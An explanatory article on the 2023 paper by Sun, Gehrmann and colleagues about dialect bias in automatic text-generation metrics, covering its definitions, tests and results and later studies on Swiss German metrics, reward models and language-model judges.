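# Dialect-robust evaluation of generated text: the 2023 paper by Jiao Sun, Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues

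## What did Gehrmann and his coauthors claim, and why might a metric penalise a dialect?

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-generated text, such as a translation or a summary. Researchers rely on metrics because human judges are slow and expensive. Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023) reported in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* that the leading metrics of the time often scored a sentence with the wrong meaning higher than a sentence with the right meaning in another dialect.

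The paper's main example is Portuguese. Suppose a translation system writes good European Portuguese, and the metric compares its output with translations by Brazilians. The wording sometimes differs even where the meaning is the same, so the system scores lower than an equally good one that sounds Brazilian. Anyone who sees only the scores will think it translates worse. In the paper's own version of the example, the effect is the same, but the cause is that the metric was trained only on Brazilian data.

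The paper's opening figure shows two real cases, one in Indian English and one in Portuguese, where the two national varieties have different words for breakfast. In both cases, Google's BLEURT-20 metric gave the sentence with the altered meaning a higher score than the sentence in the other dialect.

### How a metric scores a text

Almost all common metrics score a generated text by how closely it matches a reference, a human-written text. They differ mainly in how they measure closeness.

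Lexical metrics count shared words or characters. BLEU, the best known, counts the words and short word sequences that the output has in common with the reference, and chrF does the same with short runs of characters. A made-up example shows what this means for a dialect. Let the reference be the Brazilian sentence "O café da manhã está incluído no preço" (breakfast is included in the price), and compare two candidates:

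| Candidate | Meaning | Words also in the reference | Word pairs also in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| O pequeno-almoço está incluído no preço | Same, in European Portuguese | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| O café da manhã não está incluído no preço | Opposite: breakfast is *not* included | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 |

The false sentence scores higher on both measures. Adding "não" reverses the meaning but lowers the score only slightly because it changes one word, while the European Portuguese word for breakfast replaces three Brazilian ones.

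Learned metrics were meant to overcome this dependence on surface wording. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which treats scoring as a regression problem. A large neural network F, already trained on text in many languages, converts the reference x and the candidate x̃ together into a list of numbers, v = F(x, x̃). A final layer turns v into a predicted rating, ŷ = Wv + b. Training adjusts the network and the final layer until the predictions come close to ratings that people gave to real translations. A learned metric of this type therefore imitates human raters, and it can be no fairer than the ratings and the text it learned from.

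Most of those ratings come from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that runs contests where people rate the competing translations. WMT also runs a contest for metrics, won by the metric whose scores best follow the human ratings. Google Translate was still entering the metrics contest in 2025, with *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) describe several changes in the rating method in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, their survey of evaluation practice. Raters at first compared five outputs at a time, then scored each output from 0 to 100, and more recently experts have marked individual errors.

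Not every neural metric learns from ratings. Prism uses a paraphrasing model for 39 languages to estimate how probable the candidate is as a rewording of the reference. YiSi directly compares internal representations from an existing multilingual network. COMET does learn from ratings, and it can also perform quality estimation, scoring a translation against the source text with or without a reference. Sun and colleagues found that none of these metrics explicitly accounted for dialect.

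### Where a dialect can lose points

The most obvious reason a metric might penalise a dialect is the references it compares text against. References tend to come from a narrow range of styles, and they often leave out varieties with millions of speakers, such as Indian English and European Portuguese. More references in more dialects would help, but Sun and colleagues point out that producing them is often not feasible.

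Training text is another possible reason. Pu and colleagues trained their metric on 479,000 rated translations in 12 languages, with English heavily overrepresented and Portuguese absent. The metric can therefore score Portuguese only by transfer from other languages, drawing on any Portuguese in the general text its network was trained on beforehand. Such transfer works to a degree. Pu and colleagues found that adding rated languages improved scoring in languages without any ratings, and that a large network gained more from this than a small one. But the scenario Sun and colleagues describe, a metric with only Brazilian training data, does not literally apply here. If this metric's scores lean towards Brazil, the more likely cause is the general text, or that different words look like different content.

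Raters can also introduce bias. According to the documentation for Google Research's metric *BLEURT*, most of its training data came from people who judged how well a translation expressed the meaning of the reference. Although that question doesn't concern dialect, their answers closely followed fluency, which readers judge by ear. A Brazilian might find a correct Lisbon sentence slightly off and mark it down, and a metric trained to imitate such ratings would learn to do the same. Gehrmann and colleagues had noted in their survey that even whether a rater considers a sentence grammatical, which seems an objective judgment, may depend on the rater's dialect.

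Riley, Dozat and colleagues (2022) designed a test set, *FRMT*, with this possibility in mind. They commissioned professional translations from English into two regional varieties each of Portuguese and Mandarin, then checked metrics against expert raters from both the matching region and the other one. Dozat and Garrette also worked on the 2023 paper.

Quality estimation without a reference removes only one source of bias, the need to match a Brazilian sentence. The score still comes from a network trained on particular texts and particular raters' judgments, and without a reference it depends entirely on that training. Sun and colleagues note that COMET's training data and rater pools do not cover all the dialects of interest, so many dialects are new to it. Their experiments establish that there is a bias, but Sun and colleagues do not break the training data or the raters down by dialect,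 or measure how much each source contributes.

### The argument about incentives

Sun and colleagues argue that a biased metric misrepresents the quality of a system that serves several dialects, and so discourages its developers from improving it. If the metric favours Brazilian Portuguese, it is easier to get a good score with a system that writes only that variety. Speakers of other varieties then get a worse product, or none in their own dialect, even if nobody intends this.

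This argument is about how developers are likely to behave, and Sun, Gehrmann and their colleagues give no example of one who dropped a dialect because of a score. The argument also depends on how people use the metric. If it took the same number of points off every European Portuguese sentence, a team working only on European Portuguese could still tell its better versions from its worse ones. The penalty would do harm if someone compared systems across dialects or set a minimum score for release. A penalty that varies from sentence to sentence is worse because it can hide real errors. A team might replace a dialect word, lose some accuracy elsewhere, and still see the score go up. It therefore matters how much a change of dialect affects the score compared with a change of meaning.

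Earlier research practice gives the argument some support. Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, a lexical metric, and that 69% used nothing else. With such heavy reliance on one metric, any bias in it could affect how the field judges new models.

Human evaluation is the natural safeguard, and the survey found it in 48 of a separate sample of 66 recent papers on text generation. But human raters catch a dialect penalty only if some of them know the dialect, and 20 of those 48 papers did not document who the raters were. Only 13 of the 66 papers reported results separately for different groups or types of input, so a developer who wanted to know whether a system was losing points on dialect would usually have had to run that check themselves.

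### Publication, and Gehrmann's part in the work

Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2022) posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 2 November. Sun, then at the University of Southern California, and Tu Vu, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did the work as interns at Google. The final version appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Toronto, where the team presented it in a poster session on 11 July 2023.

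The 2023 abstract makes a more modest claim than the 2022 one about NANO, the extra training step the authors propose as a first remedy. In 2022 they wrote that NANO also improved performance on the standard benchmark for metrics. In 2023 they wrote that it preserved the agreement with human ratings.

The paper belonged to a special theme track called "Reality Check", which drew 110 direct submissions (ACL, 2023). In the call for papers, ACL's *Main Conference* (2022), the organisers asked how far better benchmark results reflect real progress. The weaknesses they listed included systems that miss basic changes such as negation and systems that overreact to changes that should not matter. The dialect paper found both faults in the same metrics used to produce benchmark results.

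Gehrmann is the last of the nine authors. In this field the last place often goes to a senior researcher who guided the project, but the order of names does not prove that he did. ACL required everyone on an author list to have contributed substantially, which rules out a purely honorary place. The paper does not list individual contributions, so its arguments belong to all nine authors jointly.

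Before the dialect paper, Gehrmann coauthored *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* with Pu, Chung, Ankur Parikh and Sellam, and BLEURT-20 grew out of the same research. He had also worked on *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020), which extended BLEURT from English to other languages and dealt with the shortage of human ratings for many of them. BLEURT-20 was the strongest of the existing metrics in the dialect tests, but it is also the metric that fails in the dialect paper's opening figure, so Gehrmann and Sellam were reporting a fault in work that was partly their own.

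*Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, which Gehrmann wrote with Clark and Sellam, came out in February 2022, nine months before the dialect paper. In one section heading, the three call similarity to references a red herring. They argue that a metric based on similarity can reward an output that looks right but means something else, and that a handful of references cannot cover all the good ways to say a thing. They doubt that neural metrics have escaped the problem, citing a 2021 study in which Kaster and colleagues fooled several such metrics with sentences that shared many words with the reference but were not paraphrases of it. The dialect paper adds the opposite case, in which a metric penalises a faithful paraphrase because it shares too few words with the reference.

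They also argued that no single number can describe a system, so no paper should rely on only one metric. For translation, they recommended using a lexical metric such as BLEU or chrF together with a learned one such as COMET or BLEURT. This is sensible general advice, but it protects a dialect only if the two metrics don't share a bias, and both kinds usually compare the output with the same reference.

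The survey covers dialects only briefly. Sun and colleagues cite it for the observation that translation systems are usually judged against references whose dialect is "generally unspecified". In their discussion of datasets, Gehrmann and colleagues describe studies in which language-understanding systems did worse on African American Vernacular English, and they note that leaving a dialect out of a dataset can amount to treating it, and its speakers, as illegitimate. They considered the situation worse for text generation. The most popular datasets covered only the English of large British and American news sites, and no popular dataset could be used to measure the gap between dialects.

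## When is a metric robust to dialect, and how did the paper test it?

Sun and colleagues define dialect robustness, a weaker version of it that a real metric could satisfy, and dialect awareness, which is meant for users who want a particular dialect.

### The definitions

Let m be a metric, and let y and y′ be two texts that mean the same but are in different dialects, d and d′. The metric has dialect robustness if, for every such pair,

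m(y) = m(y′)

The formula means that texts with the same meaning get the same score in any dialect. It omits the reference for simplicity. No useful metric is likely to meet this condition, although a useless one that gives every text the same score would. A learned metric computes its score from the exact wording, so changing one word nearly always changes the score slightly, and even a harmless difference of 0.001 violates the condition.

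ϕ-dialect robustness replaces equality with a comparison. Here ϕ is a function that takes a text and returns a set of altered versions, each with a different meaning. These are the semantic perturbations. The metric now scores one text against another, with the original y in the role of the reference. It passes if

m(y, y′) > m(y, ỹ)

for every pair and every perturbation ỹ in ϕ(y). A change of dialect may cost something, but it must cost less than any of the chosen changes of meaning. The worthless metric fails, since the dialect version has to score strictly higher.

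Some invented scores show what this criterion misses:

| | Original | Dialect version | Changed meaning | ϕ-dialect robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Metric B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | No |

Metric A passes even though it scores a correct sentence 0.20 lower because of its dialect, which is enough to distort a comparison across dialects. Metric B's scores barely change with dialect, but it fails because they barely change with meaning either. The criterion therefore combines tolerance of dialect with sensitivity to meaning, so a failing metric can pass if it penalizes changes in meaning more, even if its dialect penalty stays the same.

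A pass also covers only the perturbations in ϕ, and nobody can try every possible change of meaning. Passing the test therefore can't prove robustness, although a single perturbation that outscores a dialect version disproves it. In the 2022 version of the paper, Sun and colleagues call their test "necessary but not sufficient".

Dialect awareness deals with a different situation. Suppose a user asks for Brazilian Portuguese and the system writes European Portuguese. A dialect-robust metric gives full marks, because the meaning is right, and so misses the mistake. A dialect-aware metric also receives a label for the requested dialect d, and it must satisfy

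m(y, d) ≥ m(y′, d)

where y is the text in dialect d and y′ is its equivalent in another dialect. Taken literally, the two goals are compatible: the sign ≥ allows equal scores, so a metric that ignores the label and treats all dialects alike would pass. They conflict once the metric has to mark the wrong dialect down, which is the purpose Sun and colleagues have in mind. The definition also applies only to texts with the same meaning. It leaves open whether the right meaning in the wrong dialect should beat the wrong meaning in the right one. Existing metrics had no training with dialect labels, so Sun and colleagues could try out awareness only on models of their own.

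### Can two dialects mean exactly the same?

All three definitions assume that sentences in different dialects can mean the same thing, which linguists have disputed since the 1970s. William Labov, who shaped the study of language variation, required competing forms to have "sameness of (cognitive) meaning", a condition that *Syntactic variation and dialect divergence* traces to his writing of 1972. This is easy to accept for pronunciation, since a word with a different vowel is still the same word. It is harder to accept for grammar, because a speaker may choose one construction over another to convey a different meaning.

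Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, described sociolinguistics as a search for functional explanations, or the purposes for which people say things. Romaine (1981), in *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, called it premature to extend the methods for pronunciation to syntax, and called the resulting view of syntactic variation "incoherent". Chalcraft, in *Syntactic variation and synonymy*, reports that several schools of linguistics go further and hold that every difference in form brings some difference in meaning. If that is true, no pair of texts meets the definitions' conditions, and every metric counts as robust because there is nothing to test it on.

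Sun and colleagues accept that two sentences might be equivalent for some purposes and not for others, so they choose changes of meaning blatant enough that these nuances don't matter, such as negating the main statement or altering an important detail. One can argue over whether "recently only in April" stresses the date more than "as recently as April" does, but changing April to May clearly changes the meaning of either phrase.

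This is a good reply for catching metrics that fail, but it is less help in showing that a metric succeeds, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. To show that, they would need subtle changes of meaning, which are hard to tell apart from dialect differences even in principle.

### The English test

The English sentences come from *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* by Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020), who wanted to train a program to spot 22 features of Indian English. For each feature they wrote about five minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ only in that feature. They wrote a short sentence with the feature, such as "every year inflation is there", and then edited the feature out to get a sentence acceptable in standard American and British English, "every year there is inflation".

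Sun and colleagues use the standard sentence as the original and make a third version by changing its meaning. The metric then scores the Indian English version and the altered version, each with the original as the reference. In their example the original is "as recently as April there was a big fight". Counting shared words, as a lexical metric does, shows how hard the comparison is:

| Candidate | Words also in the original | Word pairs also in the original |
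|---|---|---|
| recently only in April there was a big fight | 7 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| as recently as May there was a big fight | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 |

The sentence with the wrong month is closer on both counts. Sun and colleagues intended this, because they wanted perturbations that change a single word or phrase but alter the meaning as much as possible. To pass, a metric has to penalise that one small change more than several others.

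They used LaMDA, a Google language model built for dialogue, to write the perturbations. They gave it an instruction and five worked examples for each of three operations: replacing, inserting or deleting a word. Some of the examples change the meaning as blatantly as the argument requires. "The person I like the most" becomes "the person I like the least", and "if you're not good at communication" loses its "not". Others are milder. "A lot of things" becomes "a lot of funny things", and "we have two tailors who can make them for us" loses only "for us", which makes the sentence less complete but hardly false. If LaMDA imitated the milder examples too, some of its perturbations are weaker than the reply to Lavandera and Romaine requires.

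A coauthor then checked by hand whether each perturbation changed the meaning. If all the attempts on a sentence failed, the team dropped the sentence. If several worked, they kept one, preferring a replacement to an insertion and an insertion to a deletion. The paper describes this check only for the English data and mentions no second checker.

This is the cleaner of the two tests because little besides the dialect feature changes within each minimal pair. However, Demszky and colleagues pair "her college was there only" with "her college was there too", which arguably differ in meaning, so a lower score for such a pair may be justified.

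### The Portuguese and Mandarin test

Few languages have a list of dialect features that experts have worked out in this detail. For Portuguese and Mandarin, Sun and colleagues therefore compared whole sentences from *FRMT*, the test set of regional translations that Riley and colleagues built from English Wikipedia sentences. For Portuguese, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Take an English sentence and its two human translations, one Brazilian and one European.
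2. Let the metric score one human translation against the other. This is the dialect score.
3. Translate the same English sentence with Google Translate, and score the result against the same human translation as before. This is the machine translation score.
4. Have LaMDA change the meaning of the English sentence, translate the altered sentence with Google Translate, and score that too. This is the perturbation score.

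The Mandarin test works the same way with mainland and Taiwanese translations. Both are in simplified characters, so a difference in script can't affect the result.

The machine translation score is a check. The outputs of steps 3 and 4 come from the same system and differ only because the English differed, so a metric sensitive to meaning should score the faithful one higher. If it does, the perturbations have survived translation, at least on average. Comparing steps 2 and 4 tests robustness to dialect. If the perturbed machine translation scores higher than the human translation in the other dialect, the metric has ranked a translation with the wrong meaning above one with the right meaning.

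Google Translate did not distinguish between the varieties, and Riley and colleagues found that it leaned heavily towards Brazilian Portuguese and mainland Mandarin. If the reference is Brazilian, the perturbed sentence therefore has the advantage of matching its dialect, which is the kind of unfairness the test is meant to expose. But the perturbed sentence may also contain ordinary translation errors, which lower its score and make the test easier to pass.

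Many sentences dropped out because LaMDA produced no usable perturbation:

| | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples at the start | 148 | 2,616 | 2,227 |
| Examples with a usable replacement | 96 | 962 | 866 |
| Final sample | 115 | 1,415 | 1,252 |

Because the team preferred replacements, these make up 83% of the final English sample and a little over two thirds of the other two samples. The results therefore mostly concern errors in which one word replaces another, and give less evidence about omissions and additions.

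### From scores to a verdict

Some sentences score high under every condition and others score low, perhaps because they are long or contain rare words. These differences can be much larger than the effect of dialect. Sun and colleagues handle them with a mixed-effects regression, which models the score of example i under condition j as

σᵢⱼ = θᵢ + ϕⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The term θᵢ is a baseline for the individual example, ϕⱼ is the average effect of the condition (dialect, machine translation or perturbation), and εᵢⱼ is random noise. This ϕ is unrelated to the perturbation function above, although the paper uses the same letter for both. Every example appears under every condition, so the baselines drop out of the comparison. For a robust metric, ϕ(dialect) − ϕ(perturbation) should be positive. The size of this difference depends on the metric's scale, so it can't be used to rank metrics.

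The second analysis measures the success rate, which is the share of sentences where the dialect version scores higher than the perturbation, regardless of by how much. Unlike the first analysis, it allows comparisons between metrics. The two analyses can give different results. Suppose that on three sentences the dialect version scores 0.02 lower, 0.02 lower and 0.10 higher than the perturbation. The average difference is +0.02, which suggests the metric is robust, but the success rate is only one in three.

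A success rate slightly above one half could be luck, so Sun and colleagues apply a one-tailed binomial test. It assumes that each comparison is a coin toss and calculates the probability of getting at least n wins in T tosses:

p = Σ C(T, k) / 2ᵀ, summed from k = n to T

Here C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T comparisons are wins. A small p means coin flips would rarely produce as many wins.

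The paper runs several such tests on each metric, across languages and conditions, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For the regression results, Sun and colleagues give the corrected threshold as 0.05/5 = 0.01.

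At that threshold, a metric needs to succeed in about 62% of the 115 English comparisons to beat chance, but only about 53% of the 1,415 Portuguese ones, so the English test can easily miss a modest preference for the dialect version. The English sample is also a little less informative than its size suggests, because different Indian English versions of the same sentence, such as "the children are playing outside" followed by "isn't it?", "no?" or "na?", count as separate examples even though they are not really independent.

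ϕ-dialect robustness requires a metric to score the dialect version higher every time, but the statistical test requires much less. A metric with a 60% success rate in Portuguese would easily pass the binomial test and still score the version with the wrong meaning higher in 566 of the 1,415 examples, ignoring ties.

### Does the second test isolate dialect?

Comparing the translations isolates the effect of dialect only in part. Riley and colleagues hired 14 professional translators, three for each Portuguese region and four for each Mandarin region. For each region, one translator translated each sentence directly from the English. The Brazilian and European versions of a sentence therefore differ in translator as well as dialect, and even two translators from the same city would have worded it differently. Riley and colleagues warn that their pairs are not necessarily minimal and may reflect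 personal style.

One of their examples is a sentence about Portugal legalising same-sex marriage on 17 May 2010. They point out that the preposition before the date differs by dialect, "em" in Brazil and "a" in Portugal. But the translators also chose different wordings that are both possible in either country. The Brazilian translator wrote that the legalisation "occurred", while the Portuguese translator wrote that same-sex marriage in Portugal "was legalised". One of the translation models in the same study produced a pair that differed only in the preposition.

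In another example, the translations differ in meaning as well as style. The English is "Buses are the cheapest way to move around Natal", a Brazilian city. The words for "buses" differ by dialect, "ônibus" in Brazilian Portuguese and "autocarros" in European Portuguese. But the European version also says that buses are the cheapest way to travel through the places *near* Natal. This breaks the definitions' assumption that the two translations mean the same thing. Both examples come from the development part of *FRMT*, while Sun and colleagues used the test part, but the same procedure produced both parts.

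The selection of sentences adds to the problem. Riley and colleagues took only a third of the Portuguese test sentences, and a quarter of the Mandarin ones, from articles about things with different names in the two regions. The rest come from articles about places and other subjects with strong regional ties, or from randomly chosen good articles. Some of these sentences may contain little dialect and a lot of personal style.

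The data still contain real dialect differences. Riley and colleagues had experts from both regions mark errors in a quarter of the test set, and the average penalty was 1.73 for translations from the rater's own region and 3.55 for those from the other. Readers do notice a regional difference, but we can't tell from these penalties how much of the drop in a metric's score comes from that difference and how much from the change of translator.

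Sun and colleagues could not use a second human translation in the same dialect as a control, because *FRMT* has only one translation per region. If two Brazilian versions scored as low against each other as a Brazilian and a European one, the metric would mostly be penalising free translation rather than dialect.

Sun and colleagues offer the machine translation score as a partial substitute. All the metrics could distinguish a faithful machine translation from a perturbed one, and they conclude that the problem is specific to dialect and does not extend to other paraphrases. This doesn't follow, because the two machine translations come from the same system and share most of their wording, so a metric can separate them without handling a free paraphrase. BLEURT-20 scored the human translation in the other dialect above the faithful machine translation in only 19% of the Portuguese examples.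 Dialect could explain this, but so could the freedom that human translators take.

Sun and colleagues could have separated the two by commissioning a second Brazilian translation of a few hundred sentences. They could also have taken one human translation and changed only its dialect words, as Demszky and colleagues did for English. Riley and colleagues had already collected 23 Portuguese and 15 Mandarin word pairs, and native speakers had confirmed that only one word in each pair was right in each region.

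## Which scoring systems failed, and has the finding held up?

Sun and colleagues tested five existing metrics that compare a text with a reference. ϕ-dialect robustness requires a metric to always score the dialect version above a sentence altered to have the wrong meaning, and none of the five came close. The table gives each metric's success rate and, in brackets, the dialect version's average lead over the altered sentence, on the metric's own scale. A negative lead means the altered sentence scored higher on average.

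| Metric | English | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.53 (+0.10) | 0.59 (+0.03) | 0.59 (+0.04) |
| Prism | 0.51 (+0.34) | 0.53 (+0.06) | 0.47 (−0.02) |
| YiSi | 0.53 (−0.05) | 0.36 (−0.02) | 0.46 (−0.00) |
| BLEU | 0.49 (−12.01) | 0.35 (−8.39) | 0.35 (−0.34) |
| chrF | 0.46 (+0.03) | 0.35 (−0.05) | 0.36 (−0.05) |

BLEURT-20 did best, but with a success rate of 0.59 it still failed on about 580 of the 1,415 Portuguese sentences. The two lexical metrics failed on almost two thirds of the Portuguese and Mandarin sentences. Neural metrics did not always do better than lexical ones, since YiSi did about as badly as BLEU in Portuguese.

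Training on human ratings, which Prism and YiSi lacked, may have helped BLEURT-20, but it can't be the whole explanation. COMET was also trained on ratings, and when Sun and colleagues tested it as a quality estimation metric, its success rates were only 0.53 and 0.54, with or without a reference. Removing the reference did not solve the problem, and Prism did worse without one, falling to 0.44 in Portuguese and 0.30 in Mandarin.

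Sun and colleagues conclude from the averages that every existing metric except BLEURT-20 fails in at least one language "even in the average case". This holds for YiSi, BLEU and chrF. For Prism, the conclusion depends on the Mandarin figure of −0.02, which has a standard error of 0.02 and so can't be distinguished from zero. BLEU's average in Mandarin can't be distinguished from zero either, despite its low success rate there. This may be because BLEU can give both versions a zero, and a tie does not count as a success.

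All the metrics were sensitive to changes in meaning, and for BLEURT-20 the paper's figures let us compare that effect with the effect of dialect. In Portuguese, changing the meaning of a machine translation lowered its score by 0.10 points, while the human translation in the other dialect scored 0.07 below the unaltered machine translation. In Mandarin, the differences were 0.08 and 0.04. The human translation's lower score may come partly from the change of translator rather than the dialect.

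### How much the English test can show

No metric beat chance in English, but this is weak evidence that they fail, because with only 115 examples a metric needs 71 wins to pass the test. If BLEURT-20's true success rate in English were 0.59, as in the other two languages, it would reach 71 wins only about three times in ten. The true rate would have to be about 0.65 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference for the dialect version. The ranking of the metrics is also uncertain, because chrF at 0.46 and BLEURT-20 at 0.53 differ by only eight sentences.

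Average scores are more informative here than the share of comparisons won. BLEURT-20 and Prism scored the Indian English versions significantly higher on average. Those versions won only about half the comparisons, so their wins must have been much larger than their losses. Under YiSi, the Indian English versions won slightly more comparisons than they lost but scored lower on average.

### Swiss German, where spelling varies too

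The varieties in the paper by Sun, Gehrmann and colleagues all have standard spellings, but Swiss German has none, so two writers of the same dialect can spell the same sentence differently. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to such dialects in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*.

Aepli and colleagues started with 1,997 English news sentences, which two translators put into the dialects of Bern and Zurich. Ten machine translation systems per dialect translated the same sentences, and native speakers of each dialect rated the outputs on a continuous scale. The raters saw the English source but not the human translation, so they could not simply check whether the wording matched. Aepli and colleagues could then compare the metrics' scores with human ratings of dialect output, which Sun and colleagues did not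 have.

They also built a set of sentence triples. Sentences A and B are machine translations of the same English sentence. Both received a perfect human rating, but they differ in spelling. Sentence C is a copy of A or B with a word or phrase changed by hand to alter the meaning. In one triple, staff who "have been treated" for injuries become staff who "were punished" because of them.

A metric succeeds on a triple if

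|s(A) − s(B)| < min(s(A), s(B)) − s(C)

To pass, a metric must score both correct sentences above the false one, and the gap between the two correct sentences must be smaller than the gap between the lower-scoring one and the false one. This is stricter than the rule Sun and colleagues used. For example, a metric that scores the correct sentences 0.80 and 0.74 and the false one 0.70 fails, because the correct sentences are 0.06 apart and the false one is only 0.04 below the lower of them.

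The table shows results for Bern first and Zurich second. The correlations are between the metric's scores and the human ratings, calculated for whole systems (Pearson) and for individual sentences (Kendall).

| Metric | Correlation, systems | Correlation, sentences | Success rate on triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.135 / 0.194 |
| chrF | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.121 / 0.145 |
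| COMET-20 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.250 / 0.298 |
| COMET-22 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.243 / 0.306 |
| COMET-20-QE (no reference) | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.131 / 0.161 |
| COMET-Kiwi (no reference) | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.240 / 0.290 |
| Retrained COMET, baseline | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.221 / 0.234 |
| Baseline with spelling noise | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.237 / 0.290 |
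| Baseline with Swiss German text | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.320 / 0.347 |

The metrics were much better at ranking systems than at judging individual sentences. Averaging over many sentences cancels a lot of noise, and Aepli and colleagues had deliberately chosen systems they expected to differ noticeably. A developer could use COMET-22 to choose between two quite different Swiss German systems, but not to reliably find the bad translations within one system's output.

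Aepli and colleagues call the success rates "extremely low" and compare them with a random rate of 50%, but that is the wrong baseline for their rule. If a metric gave A, B and C independent scores from the same symmetric distribution, C would score lowest one time in three. In half of those cases, the upper two scores would be closer together than the lower two, so the rule would hold one time in six, or 0.167. COMET-22 beat that rate, at 0.243 and 0.306, while BLEU and chrF stayed close to it.

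The strength of this evidence depends on the number of triples. The Zurich rates are all multiples of 1/124, which suggests a set of 124. COMET-22 would then have succeeded on 38 triples, compared with about 21 for random scores. The triples are not independent trials, because one sentence can contribute several, and real scores for near-identical sentences are not independent either. One in six is therefore only an approximate baseline, though a better one than one in two. The practical conclusion still holds, since even the best existing metric failed on more than two thirds of the triples.

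Aepli and colleagues also tried to improve COMET, which is built on XLM-R, a multilingual network whose training text included no Swiss German. They continued XLM-R's training on about 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web, then trained the metric on human ratings as usual. This raised the success rate from 0.221 to 0.320 for Bern and from 0.234 to 0.347 for Zurich, even though the sentences had no dialect labels. Mixing in text from five other languages raised the rates further, to 0.357 and 0.452. Adding random typos to 15% of the words in the rated translations helped less.

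The study supports the general finding that metrics of 2023 were unreliable on dialects. But A and B in each triple are in the same dialect, so the study tests how well metrics handle varied spelling within a dialect, rather than whether they score one dialect higher than another.

### Reward models

Language models are now trained partly with reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. A dialect penalty could do more harm in a reward model than in a metric, because training shifts the language model toward writing that scores higher.

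In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, which many other studies call African American Vernacular English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a set of rules to convert the prompts and answers from mainstream American English. After conversion, the models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 4 points on average and by 1 to 7 points for individual models. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

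The reward models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones in the converted text. This result does not show that they score dialect lower in itself, because both answers in each pair were in the same dialect. For a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred the answer that refused when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN in the converted version.

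A separate experiment tested for a penalty by comparing scores for the same answer in both varieties. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All 17 also scored mainstream replies higher when the prompt was in African American Language.

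This looks like a uniform penalty, but it depends on the converted text. When speakers of African American Language rated the output of the rules for spelling and sound, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model that marks down awkward writing would produce the same result. Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets with mainstream rewrites. The agreement between the models disappeared:

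| | Converted by rules | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly preferred mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| Significantly preferred African American Language | 0 | 9 |
| No significant preference | 0 | 2 |

The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they are social media posts with no prompt, while reward models learn to score answers to prompts. Neither set settles the question, and Mire and colleagues call for human-written pairs in the usual format of prompt and answer.

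Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models and found no uniform penalty either. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard American English and African American Language and paired with a correct answer. Eight of the ten models had a significant overall preference for one dialect, but the effects were small (0.25 or less), and every model's preference changed direction with the type of task. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American Language. Further training of the underlying network could also reverse the preference. One 8-billion-parameter reward model favoured standard English by 0.41 points when built on the base version of Llama 3.1, but favoured African American Language by 0.19 points when built on the version trained to follow instructions.

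This contradicts Mire and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. The experiment therefore measures whether an answer scores lower when the person asking uses a dialect, not whether an answer in dialect scores lower, which is closer to the original question about metrics.

In another test, Elle varied the answer, but only by one word or word fragment at a time. When the question was what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the reward models gave higher scores to words and fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", than to those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". These words differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the result is weak evidence that reward models favor dialect, but it makes it unlikely that they simply deduct points for dialect words.

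### Language models as judges

Some researchers no longer trust metrics for dialects and instead ask a general language model to rate the text. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), a study of translation from Ukrainian into the Hutsul dialect, used such ratings as its main measure and cited Aepli and colleagues on the weakness of comparing text with references. It had no human ratings to check the model's ratings against.

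Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, did make that check. They had a language model, Gemma-3-27B, translate standard Bengali into five regional dialects. Native speakers then rated 125 of the translations from 0 to 10 without seeing any automatic scores. Gemma itself and another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the same translations. The table compares these two models' ratings with some of the metrics. Lin's coefficient is stricter than an ordinary correlation because it also falls when scores are too high, too low or too bunched together.

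| Scorer | Correlation with human ratings | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.524 | 0.506 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 | 0.395 |
| chrF | 0.470 | 0.186 |
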